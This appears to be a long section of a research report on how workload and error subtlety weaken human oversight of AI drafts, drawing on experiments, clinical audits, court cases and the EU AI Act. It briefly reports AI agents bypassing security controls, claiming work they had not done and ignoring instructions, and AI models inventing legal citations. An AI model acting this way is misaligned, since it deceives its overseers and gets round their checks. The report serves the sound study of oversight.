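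Two other manipulations had no meaningful effect. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of a £1.95 payment, did not improve accuracy. It also made no difference whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong. This counts against the idea, suggested by the much smaller coding experiment, that early errors put people on their guard. The two results don't directly conflict, though, because the programmers learned from a failed check that something was wrong, while someone who overlooked the early errors in the emissions tables had no reason to become suspicious.

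Participants' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more than any of the three manipulations. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about these attitudes a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

The planted errors differed in how easy they were to catch:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
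| Misspelt value, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts as an emission figure | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand and apply them to catch the last kind of error. Most also made the opposite mistake on one table, where only 21% accepted a correct value. Recognising that it was correct took knowledge of two ways to account for purchased electricity. Careless participants would have accepted the value, so most seem to have tried and failed to work out the answer. That may also be why a bonus didn't help.

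Even with 2,784 participants, these errors would be a poor test of whether extra work reduces detection of subtle errors most. If the criterion became half a standard deviation stricter, detection would fall by about 16 points for misspelt values, 18 for values from the wrong place and 15 for values that broke the rules. The three losses are similar because the detection rates of 82% and 31% are on opposite sides of the range where a stricter criterion reduces detection most. A proper test needs errors that unhurried people catch nearly every time, and the experiment had none.

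### Harder decisions and busier overseers

A decision can also be demanding because the case itself is hard, which is easy to confuse with load from outside. Suppose physicians miss more wrong doses in drafts for patients who take twelve medicines than in drafts for patients who take one. The longer list takes more work to check, but it also makes the error harder to spot. To measure the effect of workload separately, we would have to give physicians the same draft on a quiet morning and on a busy evening.

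Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of internal load in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They showed people 240 pictures of everyday things, such as boats and birds, blurred by different amounts of visual noise. Participants chose one of four labels, then saw the AI's choice and answered again. The AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers used brain activity, recorded by an electrode cap during the first answer, to sort each person's decisions into high and low mental workload. The analysis covered 34 people.

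When the AI was wrong, the odds that people kept their own correct answer were about a tenth as high in high-workload decisions as in low-workload ones. If they kept it 80% of the time under low workload, for example, they would keep it only 29% of the time under high workload. High workload did not make them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. People working with the AI were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, but only on low-workload decisions.

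Part of the drop may come from how Zhang and colleagues defined it. With four labels to choose from, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers. The researchers counted people who switched to the AI's wrong answer as relying too much on the AI, but excluded those who kept their own wrong answer. People give more wrong first answers on hard pictures, so those pictures also produce more cases where only switching counted.

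Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is wrong on 100 easy and 100 hard pictures, and that people adopt its answer in 30% of disagreements on both. On the easy pictures, people are right at first 90 times and give a different wrong answer from the AI's 5 times. The measure of correct self-reliance is then 63 / (63 + 27 + 1.5), or 69%. On the hard pictures, they are right at first 40 times and give a different wrong answer 40 times, so the measure is 28 / (28 + 12 + 12), or 54%. The odds are nearly halved, even though people are equally likely to adopt the AI's answer when they disagree with it. The real drop was considerably larger, so the difference in people's first answers probably doesn't fully explain it.

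The larger problem is that the noise in the picture made people work harder but also removed the evidence that would have shown them the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore raised the load and lowered the salience of the AI's errors at the same time. The electrode recordings don't solve this, because the researchers used brain activity as a sign of how difficult each person found the picture. A second task, such as remembering a string of digits while looking at the same pictures, would have raised the load without removing that evidence.

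People can also rely on a machine too little when a task is hard. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal, with and without a diagnostic aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between people. With the aid, everyone did worse than an ideal user of it would have done. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they didn't increase their reliance on it enough in either case. Workload varied only with the difficulty of the task, so this result is also about hard decisions rather than busy people.

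These two experiments seem to disagree, but both results could occur if overseers always give equal weight to their own evidence and the aid's. If the two sources are independent and each gives a graded reading, the highest possible combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values. Equal weighting gives the sum of the two d′ values divided by √2.

| Overseer's own d′ | Aid's d′ | Best possible d′ | d′ with equal weights | Share lost |
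|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.06 | 1.77 | 14% |

The overseer loses more when the aid gets better and when the task gets harder, as in the experiment with 127 people. A harder task also leaves the overseer's own evidence too weak to outweigh the aid when it's wrong. They then accept more of its mistakes, as in the experiment with blurred pictures, even though they don't trust the aid any more than before.

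A rise in accepted errors is therefore poor evidence that people trust an AI too much. In all three rows, giving the aid more weight would make the overseer more accurate, even though they would also accept more of its wrong suggestions.

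## Reports from users and records of errors that got through

Records from everyday use cover real workloads, which experiments can only imitate, but they leave out errors that nobody notices. They undercount subtle errors most, because a later reader will probably spot an obvious error that the overseer missed but may never notice a subtle one. Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, note that published cases of subtle misstatements by AI are difficult to verify.

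This undercount can hide the effect the claim predicts. In the report's first example, a long day raises the physician's misses from 2 to 5 per 100 wrong names and from 30 to 55 per 100 wrong doses. If patients or colleagues later report 90% of the missed names but only 10% of the missed doses, the clinic's records will show about 2.7 more wrong names and 2.5 more wrong doses per 100 of each, as if load affected both equally.

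If people report the same share of each type of error on busy and quiet days, the records still give the correct ratio of busy-day misses to quiet-day misses for that type. They would correctly show that missed name errors rose 2.5-fold and missed dose errors 1.8-fold, but they would not show that most of the additional misses were wrong doses.

### What users of AI agents report

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts describing an agent that had departed from what its user expected, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Bypassing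 a security control made up only 1.3%.

These shares don't show how often each kind of failure happens. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, so Reddit may over-represent noticeable failures. They also excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task, so the posts provide little evidence about errors like a wrong dose.

The researchers then had 73 experienced users read short scenarios, each illustrating one kind of failure, and rate how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control or reporting work that the agent had not done, as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61.

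These ratings don't measure how often people detect failures. Participants were told what the agent did, so nobody had to find the failure in a long log. People may also assume that a hidden failure must be a serious one, which would produce the same correlation. The study also didn't measure how busy anyone was. If the ratings are accurate, the errors that overseers under load miss most would tend to be the more serious ones.

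Users' memories are no better as a record. When the researchers first asked participants to describe a failure they had experienced, the answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Even the prompted answers include only failures that users noticed. One person in 14 said an agent had exposed sensitive information, which could mean this is rare or users seldom find out.

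### Invented citations in court filings

Some errors that anyone could expose in moments still get through. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and people cite them in legal filings. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. According to Vaquill, a vendor that analysed the database, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. That was up from 1,455 on 17 May, an increase of about five cases a day.

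The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute in California over a Labrador called Kyra. One lawyer cited two invented cases in a filing. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited the same cases in its own filings, including a draft court order. A judge then signed the order.

An invented citation is subtle by this report's definition because nothing about it stands out. Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a cited case exists is to check. But the check is easy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a federal judge on a lawyer's claim that she manually checked citations. The judge called the claim obviously false because a manual check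 would have instantly shown that each citation was fake or inaccurate.

These misses therefore suggest that people didn't check, as when the physician left the chart unopened, rather than that they checked and missed the error. Even a warning may not prompt a check. The Straits Times describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

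The Straits Times also reports that time pressure is adding to the problem. This is plausible, but the database doesn't record workload or count the filings that people checked properly, so it can't show whether busy lawyers miss more. Many of the people involved aren't lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict, in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Some of them may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case.

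The same analysis sorted 3,609 errors by kind. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These shares cover only errors that courts noticed, so they don't show how often people make each kind. A judge can expose an invented case with a search, but has to read the opinion to discover that a brief misrepresents it. If courts noticed 80% of invented citations and 20% of misrepresentations, misrepresentations would actually be about twice as common as invented citations.

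Courts don't record everything they notice, either. The judge in the New York case deliberately left real cases with mischaracterised holdings off the list of fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) adds that courts sometimes spot fake material without mentioning it, and that many rulings never reach the legal database where researchers would find them.

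### What physicians correct before signing

Medical notes should be a better source, because researchers can compare a note with a recording of what the doctor and patient said. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, which a clinician then reviews and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three such products. Of the 565 drafts, 31.3% contained at least one verified error. Common errors included wrong medication details and, in notes of telephone calls, physical examinations that could not have taken place. But no clinician reviewed these drafts for signature, so the study doesn't show which of these errors an overseer would miss.

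*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to everyday practice. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes and reported a problem in about a third of them. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3%. These figures exclude any errors the physicians overlooked.

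In a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, physicians left 143 unedited. About 46 of these would contain an error if the physicians had chosen them without regard to accuracy, and none would if they had left only correct drafts unedited. The researchers didn't check the signed notes, so the actual number is unknown.

Edit logs, by contrast, mostly show the errors people caught. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often revise names, medication dosages and test details in AI drafts, but without a count of the errors they missed, nobody can calculate what share they caught.

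*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined errors in 217 notes dictated by physicians, including errors that remained after the notes were signed. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with the original recording.

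| Kind of error | Before physician's review | In signed note | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in place of the right words | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Misheard words | 99 | 58 | 41% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Wrong numbers | 12 | 10 | 17% |

Nonsense presumably stands out more than a missing word or a wrong number, and physicians removed a larger share of it. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that still reads like an ordinary prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the words back.

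Salience doesn't explain everything, though. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6, about as steeply as nonsense errors did, perhaps because physicians read that part of a note more carefully. The counts are also net changes, since physicians sometimes rewrote or cut passages.

Zhou and colleagues didn't record workload. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, but the data don't include how many minutes physicians spent reading them. The audit suggests that reviewers miss more subtle errors than obvious ones, but it doesn't show whether a heavy workload widens the gap. It also predates AI scribes, whose drafts are more fluent and probably contain less nonsense.

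No published audit seems to record both the types of errors left in AI-written notes after signing and the clinician's workload. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, call for studies that follow errors into the signed note and then into later notes, referrals and other AI tools that may reuse them. They point out that omissions are especially hard to detect because a note doesn't show what is missing.

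Two experiments give limited evidence about which errors survive editing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents with limited time edited summaries written by an AI and by physicians. Senior doctors judged that the edited AI summaries contained somewhat more invented material, most of it minor, than the edited physician summaries. Neither experiment separates the effect of haste from the effect of the draft.

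### How many systems depend on human checking

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 74% of deployed agents rely primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents 23 systems. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by an AI model. The answers therefore show that human checking is common, but they don't establish that it is always the main safeguard.

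In the same survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The data come from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also found that people who build products with language models rely heavily on human judgement to evaluate them.

Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an AI model score its confidence in each output. They sent low-confidence outputs to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. A plausible error in an output with a high confidence score therefore reaches an expert only if it falls in the sample. But the random sample could supply the evidence that other records lack.

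### What a useful record would contain

A clinic could test the claim in everyday use by drawing a random sample of the AI's original drafts, including those that physicians later corrected. A second person would check each draft against the chart without knowing what the physician had done with it or how busy the physician had been. Comparing these findings with the messages physicians sent would give hit rates and false alarm rates.

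*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) shows that something similar can happen in production. It compares reviewers' verdicts on whether an agent had completed its task with independently reviewed labels. For one agent, the reported percentages imply that people working alone accepted about 35% of failed tasks as complete, compared with about 15% for people working with an AI judge. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the comparison doesn't grade the failures by how noticeable they were or include workload.

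The clinic would also have to grade how noticeable each error is, for instance by testing whether unhurried physicians catch it. For AI agents, a possible starting point is *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs and marked where each error began and whether anything in the log contradicted it. In 72% of the runs, contradicting evidence appeared before the failure. An overseer could therefore have found the error in those runs, but this doesn't show that the error would have stood out.

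The second checkers also need a fixed standard. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same possible errors twice, first with strict instructions and then with lenient ones. It confirmed 9.3% of them the first time and 79.0% the second. A clinic that changed its standard between quiet and busy months could create a false effect of load or hide a real one.

Second checkers miss errors too. Each of the two annotators in the dictation audit missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. Suppose 100 drafts contain wrong doses, 50 fairly noticeable and 50 very plausible, and that physicians and second checkers each catch 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Physicians catch 55 of the 100. Second checkers also find 55, of which 45 are noticeable, and physicians will have caught about 77% of those 55. If the clinic counts only the errors that second checkers find, it will estimate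 that its physicians catch about 77% of wrong doses, when they actually catch 55%.

To track workload, the clinic could log queue length, the hours since the shift began, the time spent on each draft and whether the physician opened the chart. The last item would help distinguish checks that physicians skipped from checks that failed. Busy evenings may bring more complicated patients, so the fairest comparison would assign some routine drafts at random to busy or quiet hours.

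With the miss rates in the example at the start of this section, such a study would need roughly 85 wrong names and 85 wrong doses at each level of workload to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two losses. If one draft in 100 contained each kind of error, the clinic would have to recheck about 17,000 drafts. Seeding the queue with deliberate errors would reduce that number considerably.

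## What follows for human oversight of AI systems

The protection a human check provides depends on the AI's mix of errors as well as on the overseer. Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors in a year's drafts, 150 obvious and 50 subtle, and load lowers each d′ by 1, as in the detection theory calculation. An unhurried overseer catches 99% of the obvious errors and 64% of the subtle ones, so about 20 errors get through. Under load, the same overseer catches 91% of the obvious errors and 26% of the subtle ones, so about 50 get through.

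Now suppose a better model makes only 10 obvious errors but the same 50 subtle ones.

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 200 | 60 |
| Errors that get past an unhurried overseer | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that get past an overseer under load | 50 | 38 |
| Overall catch rate under load | 75% | 37% |

The overall catch rate under load halves, although the overseer catches each kind of error at the same rate as before. Patients are still better off with the better model, because they receive 12 fewer errors. A clinic that tracks only the overall catch rate could wrongly conclude that its physicians had become careless.

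These figures also depend on how load affects the overseer. If its only effect were that the overseer approved 20% of drafts unread, about 56 errors would get through with the old model and 27 with the better one. Improving the model would then help more, because an overseer who doesn't read a draft misses its obvious errors as well as its subtle ones.

### Testing overseers with seeded errors

A clinic can estimate its physicians' hit rates by adding known errors to the queue, as long as the software stops any seeded draft from reaching a patient. Obvious errors, such as swapped names, are the easiest to make, but they produce a misleadingly high hit rate. Out of 100 seeded wrong names, the physician under load catches about 91. A manager who applies that rate to the better model's 60 errors will expect five or six to get through, but 38 will.

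Obvious seeded errors still help measure lapses, but a clinic needs subtler ones to find out what the physician misses in the drafts they do read.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) offer a way to grade planted errors by subtlety, though they tested AI reviewers instead of people. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers at three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. For numbers, a subtle error might change the second decimal place, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They also had each reviewer read a clean copy of every paper to measure false alarms. They warn that the levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be harder to catch than a "subtle" numerical one.

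A clinic could similarly seed a warfarin dose of 50 mg, far above any usual dose, and one of 5 mg for a patient who takes 2.5 mg. It would need to check the grading by measuring how often unhurried physicians catch each error. It would also need a fair number of seeded errors, because if a physician catches 5 of 20 subtle ones, the true catch rate could be from about 11% to 47%.

Seeding errors may change the behaviour it measures, because it makes errors less rare. If seeding raises the share of drafts with a wrong dose from 2% to 10%, the hit rate of the ideal reviewer from the discussion of rare targets rises from 17% to 46%. This increase is a reason to seed errors all year. A one-week test would overstate how well the reviewer does during the rest of the year.

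Seeds also let a clinic tell physicians what they missed. Programmers in the coding experiment fixed more silent defects after receiving such feedback, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Limiting the volume of work

The most direct remedy is to reduce the load. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on careful review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to leave some outputs unread or read each less carefully. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid on average. This is good evidence that less time per item makes reviewers more lenient, but it doesn't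 compare subtle flaws with obvious ones.

Naito argues that hiring reviewers only postpones the problem if the work keeps growing at a steady percentage. If the work grows by a fraction g each year, it catches up with a doubling of capacity in ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth. Patient messages rose by about 20% a year between 2020 and 2025. If that continued, a clinic that doubled its staff would return to its original workload per person in less than four years. Capping the number of items that reviewers accept stops their workload from growing, unless each item also takes longer to review.

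The argument is theoretical, and Naito applies it only to settings where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts. A clinic is a borderline case, because it controls how many patients it accepts but not how often they write.

With a cap, the clinic also has to decide what to do with the remaining drafts. Suppose the physician can read half of the better model's drafts without hurrying or all of them in a hurry. Reading a random half catches about 21 of the 60 errors, and reading everything in a hurry catches 22, so the cap achieves nothing if the other half go out unread. But if the clinic can pick a half that contains 80% of the errors, for instance by choosing drafts that mention a dose, the physician catches about 34.

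*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in its analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. How well this works depends on how reliably the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to make a subtle error obvious before the overseer reads it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which researchers at Accenture, a consulting firm, wrote two company summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw plain text. A second group saw possible errors in orange and, in blue, a list of information missing from the text. A third group also saw purple marks on passages that matched the prompt or other sources.

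| | Plain text | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | not significant | 61% |

People with plain text missed more errors than those with highlighting, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. The effect on omissions is especially useful because omissions are so hard to notice. Marking passages that were probably correct took people more time and didn't help them find more omissions.

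Participants had 70 hours to finish, so the experiment doesn't show what highlighting does for someone in a hurry. People also did some of the highlighting, which represented a hypothetical tool that may have worked better than a real one. The experimenters planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article gives no separate detection rate for them. That rate would show whether people stopped checking the unmarked text, as mammogram readers seem to have done when software marked nothing.

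A highlighter can make people miss more unmarked errors and still be worth using. Suppose people catch 90% of the subtle errors it marks and half as many of the unmarked ones as they would without it. For the overseer under load, detection of unmarked subtle errors falls from 26% to 13%. The highlighter then has to mark only 17% of subtle errors to break even:

(26 − 13) / (90 − 13) = 17%

To help an unhurried overseer, who catches 64% of errors alone, the tool has to mark 55% of them. The same imperfect tool could therefore help a physician who is rushed at nine in the evening but harm one who has more time at nine in the morning.

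The tool's usefulness also depends on what it compares the text with. The experimenters checked ChatGPT's text against the prompt and outside sources. In the study of uncertainty described earlier, marks that only showed where a model was unsure didn't make people better at detecting its errors.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning is easier to provide than a highlighter, but it doesn't show people where to look. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified 60 images of fictitious tissue samples, mostly with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and then 25 more on their own.

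In the first experiment, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The accuracy was the same, but the group told about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and carried less of the AI's bias into the images they classified alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much bias people picked up.

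The third experiment added a group who worked without AI, and people with AI made more errors than this group even when they had read the warning. In an earlier study by the same researchers with a similar task, people could classify the samples well on their own, and the AI's errors were noticeable. The warnings therefore probably helped people reject errors they could already see, but it is much less clear whether they help with subtle errors.

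Signal detection theory suggests that warnings could help reviewers under load catch more errors, but would also cause more false alarms. If a warning lowers the busy physician's threshold for flagging a draft by half a standard deviation, the physician catches 44% of wrong doses instead of 26%, but also flags 13% of correct drafts instead of 5%. In an evening with 38 correct drafts, that means about five unnecessary flags instead of two, and the physician may soon return to the old threshold. None of the three experiments varied workload, so they can't show how long a warning's effect would last on a busy evening.

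### AI assistants for overseers

An AI assistant could give an overseer information that a warning can't, but the overseer may also adopt the assistant's mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying.

People answered alone or with one of two assistants. One, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, showed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other, which used Google's Gemini, split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer and compared it with the model's unaided answer.

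| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Groups right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Groups right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Groups right on all questions, Sonnet assistant | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Groups right on all questions, Gemini assistant | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hides most of the change. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone gets about 347 wrong. Unassisted groups answer 127 of those correctly, while groups with the Sonnet assistant answer 71 correctly. On the questions Sonnet gets right, the assisted groups gain about 48 correct answers. That gain nearly offsets the loss of 56, but the loss matters more for oversight because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors.

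Showing people alternative answers didn't solve the problem. In the dataset about lying models, when the answer the assistant ranked first was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer the assistant ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. They may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or made the same mistake independently.

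Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistants caused the differences. The models could also search the web when they answered some of the questions alone, but the assistants couldn't. The study didn't vary workload or grade the errors by how obvious they were, so it is evidence that assistance can weaken oversight but not that it does so mainly for subtle errors.

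The assistant's design probably matters. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict. They also suggest asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice, although this didn't protect people in the heart sound experiment.

### Whether AI reviewers share the weakness

A clinic could also have a second AI check the drafts. AI reviewers don't get tired, but they also miss subtle errors more than obvious ones. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, almost all of the 12 systems caught a larger share of blatant errors than of subtle ones. The three strongest caught between 57% and 73% of subtle errors. Two small models trained for reviewing caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones. Newer models have replaced some of those in the benchmark, so current reviewers may do better.

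The benchmark showed the effect of not checking, though it had no equivalent of a heavy workload. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, reviewed the astrophysics papers twice, using the same model and tools. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read each paper, ran no checks and caught 28.8% of the errors. Given detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' claims and caught 61.0%.

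Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never opened a cited paper, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a reviewer built by the researchers, has to retrieve cited papers and caught 46.7%. The difference may not be due to retrieval alone, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies. It had no advantage in machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well. Still, the astrophysics result suggests that AI reviewers, like physicians, need a compulsory check, because having access to a cited paper or a patient's chart doesn't ensure that they open it.

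For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in clean papers were clearly false alarms, but the share was much higher for mathematics.

An AI reviewer could make up for much of the drop in error detection when a human reviewer is under load. Suppose the AI catches 65% of the 50 subtle errors and the physician acts on every correct flag. If the physician under load also catches 26% of the remainder, about 13 errors get through instead of 37. If the AI and the physician tend to miss the same errors, and the physician catches only 10% of the remainder, about 16 get through, which is still most of the benefit. Detection rates from scientific papers may not apply to patient messages, however.

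### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even an overseer with plenty of time needs a reason to keep checking drafts that are nearly always correct. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that employers have to pay more for this checking as AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they call the problem a "human-AI contracting paradox".

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. The AI makes an error with probability p, and an overseer who makes an effort catches it with probability q. If the employer pays only for correct final outputs, the overseer's effort affects their pay only when the AI has made an error and they catch it, which happens with probability p × q. Suppose that checking a draft takes effort worth $1 to the physician, and that the clinic pays a bonus B for each correct message.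 Checking is worthwhile for the physician only if

B × p × q > $1

With a q of 64%, the bonus has to exceed about $16 if one draft in 10 contains an error, $156 if one in 100 does, and $1,560 if one in 1,000 does. The clinic also has to pay it for nearly every message, because nearly all of them would be correct without any checking. If load lowers q to 26%, the minimum bonus at one error in 100 rises to $385.

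The same reasoning suggests that people will first drop the checks that take more effort. Glancing at the name takes almost none, but opening the chart takes more, so a bonus too small to justify opening the chart may still justify the glance. Weak incentives could therefore make people miss more subtle errors than obvious ones even if their ability to detect both stayed the same.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might rationally adopt AI more slowly, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* similarly predicts that a very good algorithm can lead to worse combined results than a weaker one, because people stop making an effort. In the example with 200 errors, this would take a large drop in effort. The better model makes only 60 errors, so more would get through than with the old model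 only if the physician under load caught fewer than 10 of them instead of 22.

Planting errors in drafts makes vigilance cheaper to reward. If 5% of drafts contain a planted wrong dose and the clinic pays about $31 for each one caught, a physician who checks every draft earns an average of $1 per draft, however rare real errors become. This assumes that physicians can't learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those.

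The evidence on bonuses is mixed. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference in the large experiment with emissions tables. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people tend to accept AI advice when they have no incentive to check it. When bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement adds the most, people working with AI got better results, but the bonuses also raised their cognitive load, and they completed fewer tasks.

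### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
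- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention workload, fatigue or the time available for each decision, and it sets no minimum detection rate. Even if a system gives its overseer clear information and a stop button, an employer could still ask that person to approve hundreds of outputs an hour. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the article doesn't state this.

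The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias calls for something similar to the warnings that Vicente and Matute tested. Those warnings helped, but people still made more errors than they would have without AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. Workload is part of that context, and the employer usually controls it.

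For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. Two independent overseers under load who each catch 26% of subtle errors would together catch 45%. They would catch fewer if the same resemblance fooled both.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying these articles, which could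 cover how much time an overseer needs or how to test which errors they catch.

### How far to rely on human review

Relying on human review alone has another problem besides missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the skills supervision requires, because people get less practice at the work. An overseer who once knew the usual warfarin doses by heart may need to check the chart more often. If so, errors obvious to today's physicians could become subtle to those who have mostly approved drafts.

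Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless consider human oversight essential, because agents can take harmful actions that nobody foresaw and developers can't test every possible sequence of steps in advance. They recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to maintain their skills.

Human judgement also adds information that a second AI may not. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. People's errors were less correlated with each model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust the groups or Sonnet would have been right on about 78% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

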